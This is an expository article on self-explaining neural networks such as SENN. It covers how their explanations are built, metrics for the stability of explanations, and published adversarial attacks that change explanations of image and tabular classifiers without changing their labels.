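# Instability of explanations from self-explaining neural networks

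## What a self-explaining network is and what it promised

A self-explaining neural network outputs an explanation with each prediction and computes the prediction from the quantities the explanation shows. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, proposed the best-known design, usually called SENN, and trained it so that similar inputs would receive similar explanations. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, slightly altered the pixels of a handwritten 9 and got an explanation close to that of a 2, though the network still labelled the image 9.

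### Explanations added afterwards and explanations built in

Most methods for explaining a neural network are post hoc, meaning they are run on a network that has already been trained for accuracy. LIME, for instance, runs the network on many altered copies of one input and fits a simple model to the outputs. SHAP divides the prediction among the input features using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff.

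Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued against relying on such methods in courts and hospitals. An explanation that matched the network everywhere would be the network, and nobody would need the original. Any separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and its user cannot tell where. It may also produce the right outputs using the wrong features. In Rudin's example, a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, which both correlate with race in the data. A second model could imitate its predictions fairly well with a rule about race, even though the first model doesn't use race. Rudin recommends models whose form people can follow directly, because the explanations they give are faithful to what they compute.

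Post-hoc explanations also turned out to be unstable. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for tiny image changes that moved the highlighted regions elsewhere without changing the predicted label. They gave the example of a clinician who chooses a biopsy site from the highlighted regions. Random noise was sometimes enough to change the explanations. When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added it to images of digits in their companion paper, *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), the explanations varied considerably, LIME's most of all, though the classifier's probabilities barely changed.

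Built-in explanations answer Rudin's complaint fairly directly, because the numbers they show are the ones used to compute the prediction. They do much less to keep explanations stable. A network can accurately show which concepts it used and still use very different ones for two images that nobody could tell apart. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola recognized this and concluded that they had to train for stability.

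### From a linear model to SENN

"Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks" starts from linear regression, f(x) = θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ + θ₀. It gives three reasons why people can interpret such a model: the inputs are measurements with a known meaning, each coefficient θᵢ gives the direction and size of one feature's effect, and the effects add up without interfering with one another. It then derives SENN from this model in three steps.

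First, the coefficients may depend on the input. The model becomes f(x) = θ(x)ᵀx, where a deep network computes θ(x) for each x. Statisticians have long used similar models, called varying-coefficient models, as *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) points out. Without further limits, the new model is about as powerful as any deep network and no easier to interpret, since the coefficients for one input may be no guide to how the model behaves on nearby inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore require θ to vary slowly, so that around any input x₀ the model should act like a linear model with fixed coefficients θ(x₀).

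Next, concepts replace raw features. People recognise a digit by its strokes and loops rather than by individual pixels. A concept encoder, h(x), turns the input into a short list of k numbers, each measuring how strongly one concept is present. The coefficients θ(x), which are the relevance scores, now apply to these numbers. An expert could supply the concepts, such as the irregularity of tissue that a doctor looks for in a scan, or the network could learn them.

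The last step replaces the sum with a more general function g:

f(x) = g(θ₁(x)h₁(x), …, θₖ(x)hₖ(x))

g is a plain sum in all their experiments. The explanation of a prediction is the set of k pairs (hᵢ(x), θᵢ(x)), one for each concept. A classifier has a separate relevance score for each combination of concept and class, and it normally displays the scores for the class it predicts.

A made-up case with three concepts and two classes shows the arithmetic. An image of a 7 goes in, and the network computes these values:

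| Concept | h(x) | θ(x) for "7" | Product | θ(x) for "2" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal stroke | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.80 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Closed loop | 0.1 | −1.5 | −0.15 | −1.0 | −0.10 |
| Flat base line | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.10 | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| Sum | | | 1.55 | | 0.65 |

The sum for "7" is larger, so the network predicts 7. Its explanation is that a diagonal stroke is clearly present and counts strongly for a 7. A loop would count against a 7, but the image has hardly any loop. Both numbers in a pair matter, since a large score on an absent concept contributes almost nothing to the sum.

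Real explanations look much like this, except that the concepts have no names. In one example from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, a SENN with a handful of learnt concepts classifies two digits, and Concept 3 counts strongly towards both predictions. The concept seems to stand for diagonal strokes, which appear in both images and occur mostly in 7s. Concept 4, which mostly captures stylised 2s, also counts towards the second prediction but against the first.

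### Three aims and five conditions

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set three aims for any explanation. One is explicitness, which means that a person can understand the explanation at once. They judged explicitness by looking at examples and measured the other two.

Relevance scores are faithful if they reflect what mattered to the prediction. The test for this was to remove one concept at a time by setting its score to zero, record how far the probability of the predicted class fell, and check whether larger falls went with larger scores. The additive form makes this test cleaner than it is for an ordinary image classifier, where the experimenter has to black out pixels and the result may no longer resemble a normal input.

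Stability, the third aim, means that similar inputs receive similar explanations. Some later work uses the word in a weaker sense. In *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026) call an explanation stable when the same input gets the same explanation on every run, and their network reaches 100% on that measure. LIME can fail such a test because it samples at random. A trained SENN that contains no randomness always passes, even if its explanations differ greatly between similar inputs.

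The formal definition of a self-explaining model then lists five conditions:

- P1: each product θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x) enters the output separately, so g never multiplies two of them together.
- P2: raising one of these products never lowers the output.
- P3: near any input x₀, the relevance scores change by at most a constant L times the change in the concepts, that is, ‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖. The constant may differ from one x₀ to another.
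- P4: each concept value means something to a person.
- P5: the number of concepts, k, is small.

A plain sum satisfies P1 and P2 automatically. P4 and P5 depend on the application, so the designer must ensure them. Only P3 requires special training, which adds a gradient penalty to the loss to push the network towards satisfying it. A local Lipschitz estimate measures how far the network falls short of P3. This estimate is the largest ratio that a search can find between the change in the scores and the change in the concepts.

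P3 limits how much the relevance scores θ(x) can change relative to the concepts h(x), but no condition limits how much the concepts can change relative to the input. If a faint change in the pixels changes h(x) a lot, P3 allows θ(x) to change a lot too. Even if θ(x) stays the same, the explanation changes, because it includes the concept values as well as the relevance scores. Zheng and colleagues targeted this gap with their attack.

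### How the network learns its concepts and shows them

For tabular data, where every column already has a meaning, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola left out the encoder and set h(x) = x. For images, the network had to learn its concepts, and they wanted those concepts to meet three criteria. The concepts should keep the relevant information in the input (fidelity), each input should need only a few concepts with little overlap between them (diversity), and people should be able to understand the concepts immediately (grounding).

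Fidelity comes from training h as half of an autoencoder. The encoder squeezes the image into k numbers, a second network called the decoder tries to rebuild the image from those numbers alone, and the training loss grows with the difference between the original and the copy. A sparsity penalty, which favours concept values at or near zero, is there for diversity. The network learns all its parts together by minimising

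L_y + λL_θ + ξL_h

where L_y is the classification error, L_θ the gradient penalty and L_h the penalty on the concepts. The weights λ and ξ set how much each penalty counts.

This loss has no term for grounding. After training, the developer picks the few training examples that give each concept its highest values and shows them in a small grid, and the reader works out what they have in common. "Diagonal strokes" is a name people gave to one such grid. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola admit that this part is more subjective than the rest. Because each concept's grid is fixed after training, its pictures stay the same for every input, and only the numbers next to them change.

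On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the learnt concepts were dominant colours and patterns such as stripes. They could still be useful. In one case, SENN misclassified a deer as a ship, and the explanation showed that the blue background had counted against "deer".

Self-explaining networks were supposed to provide explanations without losing much accuracy, and they lost little on these fairly easy tasks. The SENN used for the digit examples classified 99.03% of test digits correctly. On COMPAS, a set of records about criminal defendants and their risk scores, SENN reached 82.02% accuracy, compared with 78.54% for logistic regression. Its 78.56% accuracy on CIFAR-10 was similar to that of other networks of its size.

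### Related designs

Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, count SENN as a pioneer in a now large family. Three other branches also output their own concepts or scores. Prototype networks compare the input with stored examples, or parts of examples, and predict from the similarities. Concept bottleneck models first predict concepts that people have named, such as the colour of a bird's belly, and then predict the label from those concepts alone. Rationale models select part of the input, such as certain words in a review, and base the prediction on that part, so a reader learns which words the network used but not how it used them.

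Researchers still build on these ideas. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) reuses SENN's three modules and its loss almost unchanged. The security model of Shreekumar and colleagues, used to detect malware and phishing sites among other things, is a prototype network.

### Attacks, budgets and test images

An ordinary adversarial attack makes a small change to an input so that the network gets the label wrong. An explanation attack instead changes the explanation while keeping the predicted label the same. Ghorbani and colleagues defined this attack for post-hoc methods as a search for the change δ to an input x that most alters the explanation, where δ is no larger than ε and leaves the predicted label unchanged. Zheng and colleagues applied the same definition to self-explaining networks.

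As a small example, suppose that a slight change to the image moves the concept values in the table above from 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.4, while all six relevance scores stay fixed. The sums become 1.05 for "7" and 0.85 for "2". The label is still 7, but according to the explanation the image now has twice as much base line as before.

The limit ε is the perturbation budget. For images, it usually caps the change to any single pixel (the ℓ∞ norm), so an attacker may alter every pixel as long as none changes by more than ε. How much change a budget allows depends on the scale of the pixel values. On a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.3 allows a change of 30% of the range from black to white, while a budget of 8 on the common scale from 0 to 255 allows about 3%.

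Attackers usually search with projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the usual yardstick for attacks on labels, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark. One step of the search is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇J(xᵗ)))

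Here J is the quantity the attacker wants to increase, and its gradient ∇J gives the direction to move each pixel to increase it. Each step of the search moves every pixel by a small amount α in that direction, and then the projection Π brings any pixel that exceeds the budget back within it. An attack on the label uses the classification error as J, while an attack on the explanation uses a measure of how much the explanation changes, often with a penalty for losing the original label.

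PGD finds bad cases but does not prove that they are the worst. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and reached nearly the same classification error every time, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better. But their evidence is about labels, not explanations, so a better search might still change an explanation when PGD fails to.

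These experiments repeatedly use two image sets, MNIST and CUB-200-2011. MNIST contains 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Classifying them is now easy, so a failure on MNIST is hard to blame on the difficulty of the task. CUB-200-2011, from Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB-200-2011)*, has 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird. Each photograph comes with the positions of 15 body parts and with yes-or-no labels for 312 attributes, which the technical report, *CUB 200 2011*, sorts into 28 groups such as belly colour. These labels give a network named concepts to learn from. Wah and colleagues warn that some of the photographs also appear in ImageNet. Many image networks are first trained on ImageNet, so they may already have been trained on part of the CUB test set.

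## How the stability of an explanation is measured

An explanation attack needs a measure of instability to maximize, and comparing the stability of two explanations also requires a measure. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed the first such measure in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* and gave two reasons for wanting stability. First, people assume that an explanation of one prediction also holds for similar inputs, which can be true only if the explanation stays roughly constant around the input. Second, people may want to use the explanation to make predictions, for instance by using its scores as the coefficients of a small linear model. That model can approximate the original model near the input only if the scores hardly change there.

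*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. Two patients have identical symptoms and similar backgrounds, and a model gives both the same diagnosis. A clinician would expect much the same factors to explain both diagnoses.

### The local Lipschitz estimate

A function is Lipschitz continuous if some constant L exists such that its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. The usual definition covers every pair of inputs, however far apart. That is too much to ask of explanations, since nobody expects a photograph of a dog and one of a lorry to share one. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore look only at the neighbourhood of one input. If e(x) is the explanation of x, written as a list of scores, the local Lipschitz estimate at x is

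L̂(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within distance ε of x

The double bars stand for ordinary Euclidean length. A larger value means a less stable explanation.

Suppose an explanation gives three features the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a neighbouring input at distance 0.1 gets the scores 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The scores differ by 0.5, 0 and 0.5, so the explanation has moved by √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71. Dividing this by the input distance of 0.1 gives a ratio of about 7.1. If no other neighbour within ε has a larger ratio, the estimate is about 7.1.

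Small continuous changes make little sense for some data, such as a defendant's number of previous convictions. For such data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola take the maximum over the other test examples within ε of x. This finite-sample version requires only comparing pairs of examples, with no search, but it is a weaker test because it misses any nearby input outside the test set whose explanation differs sharply. It also gives no value when no other test example lies within ε of x.

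### Searching for the worst neighbour

The continuous version requires a search. If the explanation is a differentiable function of the input, the search can follow its gradient, as projected gradient descent (PGD) does. Many post-hoc methods, including LIME, do not provide such a gradient.

Gradient-based search is difficult even for saliency maps. A saliency map shows the gradient of the network's output with respect to each pixel, so a search that follows the gradient of the map needs second derivatives. Most image networks use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. The second derivative of a ReLU is zero everywhere except where the input is zero, so the search has no direction to follow.

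Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, got round this by searching on a smoothed copy of the network and then testing the resulting image on the original. They picked a target explanation, such as the one for a photograph of a cat, and changed a photograph of a dog to minimise

‖e(x′) − e_target‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

The first term draws the explanation towards the target. The second keeps the network's outputs, g, close to their original values, and γ sets the balance between the two. After a few thousand steps, the dog image had the cat image's explanation but still looked the same. The attack was run 100 times on each of six explanation methods. No predicted class changed, and the outputs typically changed by about a thousandth.

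When no gradient is available, the search has to treat the explanation method as a black box. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used Bayesian optimisation, which uses the values computed so far to estimate where the ratio is high and then tries the most promising input. They set ε to 0.1 and limited the change in each feature separately, instead of the overall distance, to make the search easier. They allowed 40 evaluations per input for LIME and SHAP, which are slow, and 200 for the other methods.

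Any value from such a search is a lower bound on the true maximum because, as with PGD, a better search might find a worse neighbour. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and 200 trials cover very little of the space around it. A high estimate therefore shows that an explanation is unstable, but a low one may only mean that the search was weak. The search ran a fifth as many trials for LIME as for saliency maps, so the smaller budget cannot explain a bad result for LIME.

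### What the first tests found

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first tested LIME and SHAP on made-up two-dimensional data. Both methods gave stable explanations of a linear classifier. For a small neural network trained on similar data, they gave very different explanations of neighbouring points and often disagreed with each other. The model, as well as the explanation method, evidently contributes to the instability.

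They then trained random forests on standard data sets from the public UCI repository. They tested only LIME and SHAP, because most of the other methods need gradients or internal activations, which a forest does not have. On the Boston house-price data, they found a neighbour extremely close to the original entry whose explanation was considerably different. For COMPAS, whose records consist of categories, they explained a logistic regression and used the finite-sample version on about 600 test records, picking the pair with the largest ratio.

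On MNIST, they estimated the ratio for 100 digits, with a convolutional network as the classifier. The worst-case changes significantly affected every method they tried, and affected LIME most, as random noise had. LIME is particularly sensitive to small changes because it groups pixels into patches and scores only a few of them.

Because ImageNet photographs are so large, the search could be repeated on only a few of them. In the example shown, a network recognised a bull mastiff with a probability of 0.7308. The altered photograph looked the same and the probability was 0.7307, but the two saliency maps were very different.

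They concluded that most current methods were not robust, and that methods which query the model on altered inputs were less stable than those which use its gradients. But a method that does comparatively well in a weak test may still be easy to manipulate. Dombrowski and colleagues attacked gradient-based methods with a far stronger search than 200 black-box trials, and could make the maps show almost anything they chose.

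Dombrowski and colleagues also explain how the gradient can change so much while the output stays the same. Images with the same output form a surface in pixel space, and the gradient at each image is perpendicular to that surface. An attacker who moves an image along the surface keeps the output constant, but the gradient turns as the surface bends. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the gradient's direction changes by at most |λ|·d, where λ is the sharpest curvature of the surface and d is the distance travelled along it. In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces joined at kinks, where the curvature has no limit. The bound therefore applies to smoothed networks, and it gets tighter as the smoothing increases.

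It is not obvious that an unstable model should have stable explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola imagine a classifier that relies partly on background noise, and on different noise in different images. Someone debugging the classifier needs to see that noise in the explanation. But a user who wants to learn about the objects in the images would rather see only what the classifier uses consistently, so the explanation should be even more stable than the model. A post-hoc method lets the user choose between these explanations, whereas a self-explaining network can't leave out noise that it uses.

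### What the ratio does not settle

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that what counts as a reasonable value of the estimate depends on the application, and they use the values only to compare methods. Even these comparisons can mislead, because the ratio depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten makes the ratio ten times larger, although the ranking of the features and the relative sizes of their scores stay the same. In a SENN, dividing every relevance score by ten and multiplying every concept value by ten would leave all the products and predictions unchanged, but the scores would look ten times more stable against changes in the input.

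Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, repeat a suggestion that the ratio should ideally be close to 1. Given the effect of scale, it is hard to see why 1 should be special. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, designed a measure that always lies between 0 and 1 so that people could compare it across methods, data sets and models. It averages over neighbours that resemble real data, which excludes odd inputs that the model would never receive, but also the inputs an attacker would choose.

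An explanation with a perfect stability score may also be worthless. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that the most stable explanation is one that never changes, whatever the input. Its ratio is zero everywhere, but it contains no information about any prediction. A stability score therefore needs to be reported with a measure of faithfulness.

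The maximum change can also differ greatly from the change a user normally sees. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a later variant that averages the change over the whole neighbourhood. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, computed both the maximum and the average on 32 data sets, with 20 small random changes to each input. One of the methods they tested was feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its average and records how far the output moves. In one group of results, the average change in its explanations was 0.27, while the largest change had a mean of 12.8 and reached 72.6.

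Those figures also show that random sampling is unreliable for detecting rare events. A change of 72.6 in one of 20 trials would by itself raise the average above 3.6, yet no average in that group exceeded 0.87. The two measures probably used separate random draws, only one of which included the large change.

### Later measures

*Maximum sensitivity.* Yeh and colleagues dropped the division and kept only the largest change in the explanation:

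max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖, over all x′ within distance r of x

An explanation attack without a particular target is designed to increase the maximum sensitivity. This can never exceed the local Lipschitz estimate for the same neighbourhood multiplied by the neighbourhood's radius, r. But the Lipschitz estimate can be arbitrarily large even when the maximum sensitivity is small, because the gradient jumps at kinks. Take a network with one input that outputs 0 when x is negative and x when it is positive. Its gradient is 0 on one side and 1 on the other. For the inputs −0.001 and 0.001, the change in gradient divided by the distance between the inputs is 1/0.002, or 500. For two inputs a hundred times closer together, it is 50,000. The maximum sensitivity is 1 in both cases, which makes it much easier to estimate by random sampling.

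Yeh and colleagues used their measure to test smoothing, which averages the explanations of many noisy copies of an input. On MNIST, smoothing reduced the maximum sensitivity of plain gradients from 0.86 to 0.23. Their infidelity, a measure of how badly the scores predict what happens to the output when the input changes, also fell from 4.12 to 1.84, so in this case greater stability did not make the explanations less faithful.

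*Relative stability.* Agarwal and colleagues objected that the original ratio ignores what happens inside the model. In their small example, a network assigned the same class to an input and all its altered copies, but some of the copies had internal representations closer to those of the other class. They argue that a faithful explanation ought to change there, because the network reached its answer differently. They proposed three measures, each restricted to neighbours with the same predicted label. The first is

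max ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / ‖(x − x′) / x‖

Each change now counts as a fraction of the original value, so the scale of the scores no longer matters. The second measure divides by the relative change in the activations of a hidden layer instead of the input. This resembles SENN's own estimate, which divides by the change in the concepts. The third divides by the change in the network's raw outputs. It becomes very large when the explanation changes and the outputs don't, as in Dombrowski and colleagues' attack.

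Agarwal and colleagues compared six explanation methods and a random control on three data sets about credit, bail and income. They used 100 test points and 50 altered copies of each. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad, the smoothing method that Yeh and colleagues had tested, did best when stability was measured as the change in the explanation divided by the change in the model's internal representations or outputs.

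Measuring each change as a fraction of the original score also has a drawback, because it gives more weight to features that started with low scores. In the earlier example, the first feature's score falls from 0.6 to 0.1, a change of 83%, while the third feature's score rises from 0.1 to 0.6, a change of 500%. Both scores change by 0.5, but the change in the least important feature counts six times as much as the change in the most important one.

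*Rank-weighted stability.* *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (Văduva, Oprea and Bâra, 2026) counts changes in the top-ranked features most, on the grounds that a manager reads only the top few reasons for a decision. It weights the change in each score by 1 divided by the feature's rank, averages the result over the neighbours, and divides by the size of the original explanation, weighted in the same way. The stability score is 1 minus this value. A score of 1 means perfectly stable, and 0 means that the explanation changed by at least its own size.

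*Astuteness.* Khan and colleagues replaced the worst case with a probability. They draw pairs of inputs from the data and keep those at most r apart. The astuteness of an explanation method is

P(‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ ≤ λ‖x − x′‖ given that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r)

Astuteness is 1 if all such pairs stay within the limit λ and 0 if none do. Because the pairs come from the data, a high value is only weak evidence that the explanations would withstand an attacker. Astuteness could be close to 1 even if every input had a close neighbour with a very different explanation, provided those neighbours almost never occur naturally.

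Khan and colleagues use this probability to link the stability of an explanation to the smoothness of the model. If nearby inputs nearly always have outputs that differ by at most L times their distance, then SHAP's explanations nearly always stay within the limit λ = 2L√d, where d is the number of features. The guarantee is loose for images. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so √d is 28 and the explanation may change 56 times as fast as the output. But in their experiments, on both simulated and real data, smoother models did have more stable explanations.

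The table shows the values of four of these measures for the earlier example, with the one neighbour treated as the worst. Relative input stability is calculated assuming that the relative change in the input equals the distance.

| Measure | Original example | All scores ten times larger | Input distance 0.01 instead of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | 7.07 | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| Maximum sensitivity | 0.707 | 7.07 | 0.707 |
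| Relative input stability | 50.7 | 50.7 | 507 |
| Rank-weighted stability (higher is more stable) | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 |

### Whether the measures agree

The usual sensitivity measure and a new measure based on the ranking of the features agree in part. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) compared them using LIME, SHAP and a third method on three sets of credit data. The rank correlations were −0.70, −0.86 and −0.60, which are negative because a low sensitivity and a high rank-based score both mean a stable explanation. At that level of agreement, the two measures still differ on many individual explanations.

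Văduva and colleagues found a larger gap when they compared their measure with the local Lipschitz estimate on three business data sets. They converted the estimate to a scale from 0 to 1, with 1 as the most stable:

| Measure | Random forest | CatBoost | LightGBM | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-weighted stability | 0.927 | 0.924 | 0.863 | 0.848 |
| Lipschitz score, worst neighbour | 0.839 | 0.307 | 0.144 | 0.159 |
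| Lipschitz score, average neighbour | 0.921 | 0.494 | 0.280 | 0.291 |

The random forest has the most stable explanations by all three measures. The other models also combine many decision trees, but they build each tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. CatBoost's explanations are about as stable as the forest's by the rank-weighted measure but far less stable by the Lipschitz score, and LightGBM and XGBoost swap ranks between the two measures. Văduva and colleagues traced the gap to one or two unimportant features with very volatile scores, which dominate the Lipschitz ratio but hardly affect a weighted average. Taking the worst case over neighbours explains only part of the gap, since averaging over them narrows it without closing it.

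Studies disagree about whether LIME or SHAP is more stable. Pereira and colleagues found LIME more stable under small input changes. For models in their second-highest accuracy group, on inputs that every model classified correctly, the average change was 0.18 for LIME and 1.36 for Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, found the reverse using a different measure. They ran each method 50 times on the same input and counted how many of the top features kept a clearly separated order. When they explained a random forest on two of their four data sets, SHAP was more stable than LIME on every input.

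Differences in set-up may explain part of this. Conti and colleagues attribute SHAP's near-perfect repeatability on those two data sets to a large number of samples. Pereira and colleagues allowed Kernel SHAP 200 samples per explanation, on data with 93 features on average, so some of the change they measured may be sampling noise. LIME's stability in their tests was not clearly a strength, because its faithfulness on the same inputs was only 0.13 on a scale from −1 to 1, against 0.28 for Kernel SHAP and 0.82 for feature ablation. Ablation has an advantage here because the faithfulness test also alters features. Yeh and colleagues warned of this pattern, in which an explanation scores well on stability partly because it responds too little to the model.

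*Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that SmoothGrad was among the most stable methods but the least faithful, whereas Yeh and colleagues had found that smoothing improved both stability and faithfulness. The two groups measured faithfulness differently, so it is unclear whether smoothing reduces faithfulness in general. Yeh and colleagues used the squared error in predicting how the output changes, while Kiourti and colleagues used the correlation between the scores of removed features and the resulting drop in the output.

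Kiourti and colleagues mainly object that ordinary sensitivity doesn't separate the effect of the explanation method from that of the network. They trained two networks on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 83.9% and 56.9%, and ranked the methods by sensitivity on each. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, came last on the more accurate network and fourth on the other. Their own measure averages the change in the explanation over images for which the network gives nearly the same output, and it produced the same ranking on both networks. *There is More to Attention* (2025) describes a similar measure, which penalises a change in the explanation only if the model's behaviour stays the same.

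Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, found that which network has the more stable explanations can depend on the explanation method. They compared networks that classified chest X-rays almost equally well and measured how much the highlighted regions shifted during the last stage of training, so stability here concerns changes to the network rather than the input. InceptionV3 was more stable than DenseNet201 with one highlighting method (overlaps of 0.777 and 0.699) but less stable with another (0.643 and 0.690). They also cite LATEC, a benchmark of 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics, in which conflicting metrics made the rankings of methods unreliable. According to *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026), which draws on eleven surveys, researchers rarely acknowledge or interpret such disagreements.

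Two stable methods can still disagree with each other. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, report a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that studies should state the assumptions behind an explanation along with the explanation.

All these comparisons concern post-hoc methods. A self-explaining network has only one explanation to test, and a change in that explanation always reflects a change in the network's own computation. A tester must still decide how to scale the scores, whether to report the worst case or the average, and what to divide the change in the explanation by.

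## How training keeps the relevance scores stable, and where that fails

SENN's gradient penalty pushes the network to act like a linear model near each training example, with the relevance scores as its coefficients. The penalty made the scores steadier in the 2018 experiments, but it can be zero even for a network whose scores vary widely between neighbouring inputs.

### Why the scores need a constraint

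A network that computes θ(x) separately for each input can produce almost any function with the formula f(x) = θ(x)ᵀx, even though the formula has the form of a linear model. To output some F(x), the network can set θ₁ to F(x)/x₁ and all the other scores to zero, as long as x₁ is not zero. These scores reveal no more about F than the outputs of any other deep network do.

*Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) uses networks that have the form of a SENN with h(x) = x, plus an intercept that also depends on the input. In one of its examples, the true rule is y = x₁ + 3x₂, so the right answer at the input (2, 4) is 14. The scores 1 and 3 give 14, but so do the scores 7 and 0. Training on the labels cannot separate the two explanations, because the labels constrain only the total.

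The false scores are also unstable. They come from the formula θ₁ = (x₁ + 3x₂)/x₁, so moving the input from (0.2, 4) to (0.1, 4) raises θ₁ from 61 to 121, although the output falls only from 12.2 to 12.1.

Designers often penalise the total absolute size of the scores so that only a few are large. Hammer and colleagues argue that this makes the problem worse, because it encourages the network to put all the relevance on one feature. Their example only partly supports this argument. The penalty would discourage the scores 7 and 0, which have a total size of 7, compared with 4 for the true scores. But it would favour 0 and 3.5, which also give the right answer and have a total size of 3.5.

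They then trained such a network, with the size penalty, on 2,000 points from the rule y = 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ plus a little noise. At one arbitrarily chosen test point, the true local effects of the two features were 0.667 and 0.905. The network's scores were −0.005 and 0.009, and the intercept accounted for nearly the whole prediction. A reader would have concluded that neither feature mattered. Yet the network's mean squared error was 0.0115, close to the minimum of 0.01 that the noise allows.

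### Deriving the gradient penalty

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola derive their penalty by asking what the network would look like if its scores really were constants. The output would then depend on the input only through the concepts z = h(x), and the chain rule would give

∇f(x) = ∇_z f · Jh(x)

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the input, and ∇_z f is the gradient of the output with respect to the concepts. Jh(x), the Jacobian of h, contains the derivative of each concept with respect to each input feature.

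In a linear model, the gradient with respect to the concepts is simply the list of coefficients. The scores θ(x) should therefore equal ∇_z f. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found this hard to enforce directly, so they put θ(x) in place of ∇_z f in the chain rule and penalised the mismatch between the two sides:

L_θ = ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJh(x)‖

The blog post *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited* describes this penalty as large when the gradient of the whole network differs greatly from the gradient it would have with θ held fixed. If h(x) = x, the Jacobian is the identity, so the penalty is the distance between the gradient and the scores. At the input (2, 4) in the example above, the gradient is (1, 3), so the penalty is zero for the true scores and √(36 + 9), or about 6.7, for the scores (7, 0).

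The full training loss is L_y + λL_θ + ξL_h. A larger λ gives the penalty L_θ more weight, which favours steadier relevance scores over accuracy.

The penalty slows training because the optimiser has to differentiate an expression that already contains a gradient. Hammer and colleagues add that this takes much more memory on tables with many features. They also doubt that the exact gradient is the right target, since in a flexible network it may reflect tiny local fluctuations in the output.

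Some algebra shows what the penalty actually restricts. When the network adds up the products θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x), the product rule splits its gradient into θ(x)ᵀJh(x), which comes from changes in the concepts, and a remainder that comes from changes in the scores. Subtracting the first part leaves

L_θ = ‖h₁(x)∇θ₁(x) + … + hₖ(x)∇θₖ(x)‖

The penalty therefore limits a weighted sum of the changes in the scores. If one score rises and another falls so that their effects on the output cancel, the penalty is zero no matter how large the changes are.

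### What the 2018 experiments found

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared networks trained with and without the penalty. On MNIST, they made several slightly altered copies of the same digit. Without the penalty, the explanations for these copies varied greatly and sometimes contradicted one another. With the penalty (λ = 0.0002), they were much steadier.

One test on COMPAS compared two records that were identical except for the variable recording whether the defendant was African American. The network trained without the penalty explained the two predictions differently, while the one trained with it gave explanations that agreed. This is a reasonable test for tabular data, where an analyst may well want to know whether race alone changes the reasons given. But agreement between the explanations does not show that the network treats the two people alike, since the score for race could be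 large and the same in both.

They also varied λ on COMPAS and on a set of breast cancer records. Stronger penalties made the scores more stable. Stability generally traded off against accuracy, but the penalty often improved accuracy, probably because it kept the network from fitting noise in the training data.

The penalty lowered accuracy on MNIST only slightly, from 99.11% without it to 98.7% with λ at 1, the strongest setting. On 10,000 test digits, that is an increase from 89 errors to about 130, or nearly 50% more, though errors are rare on this task.

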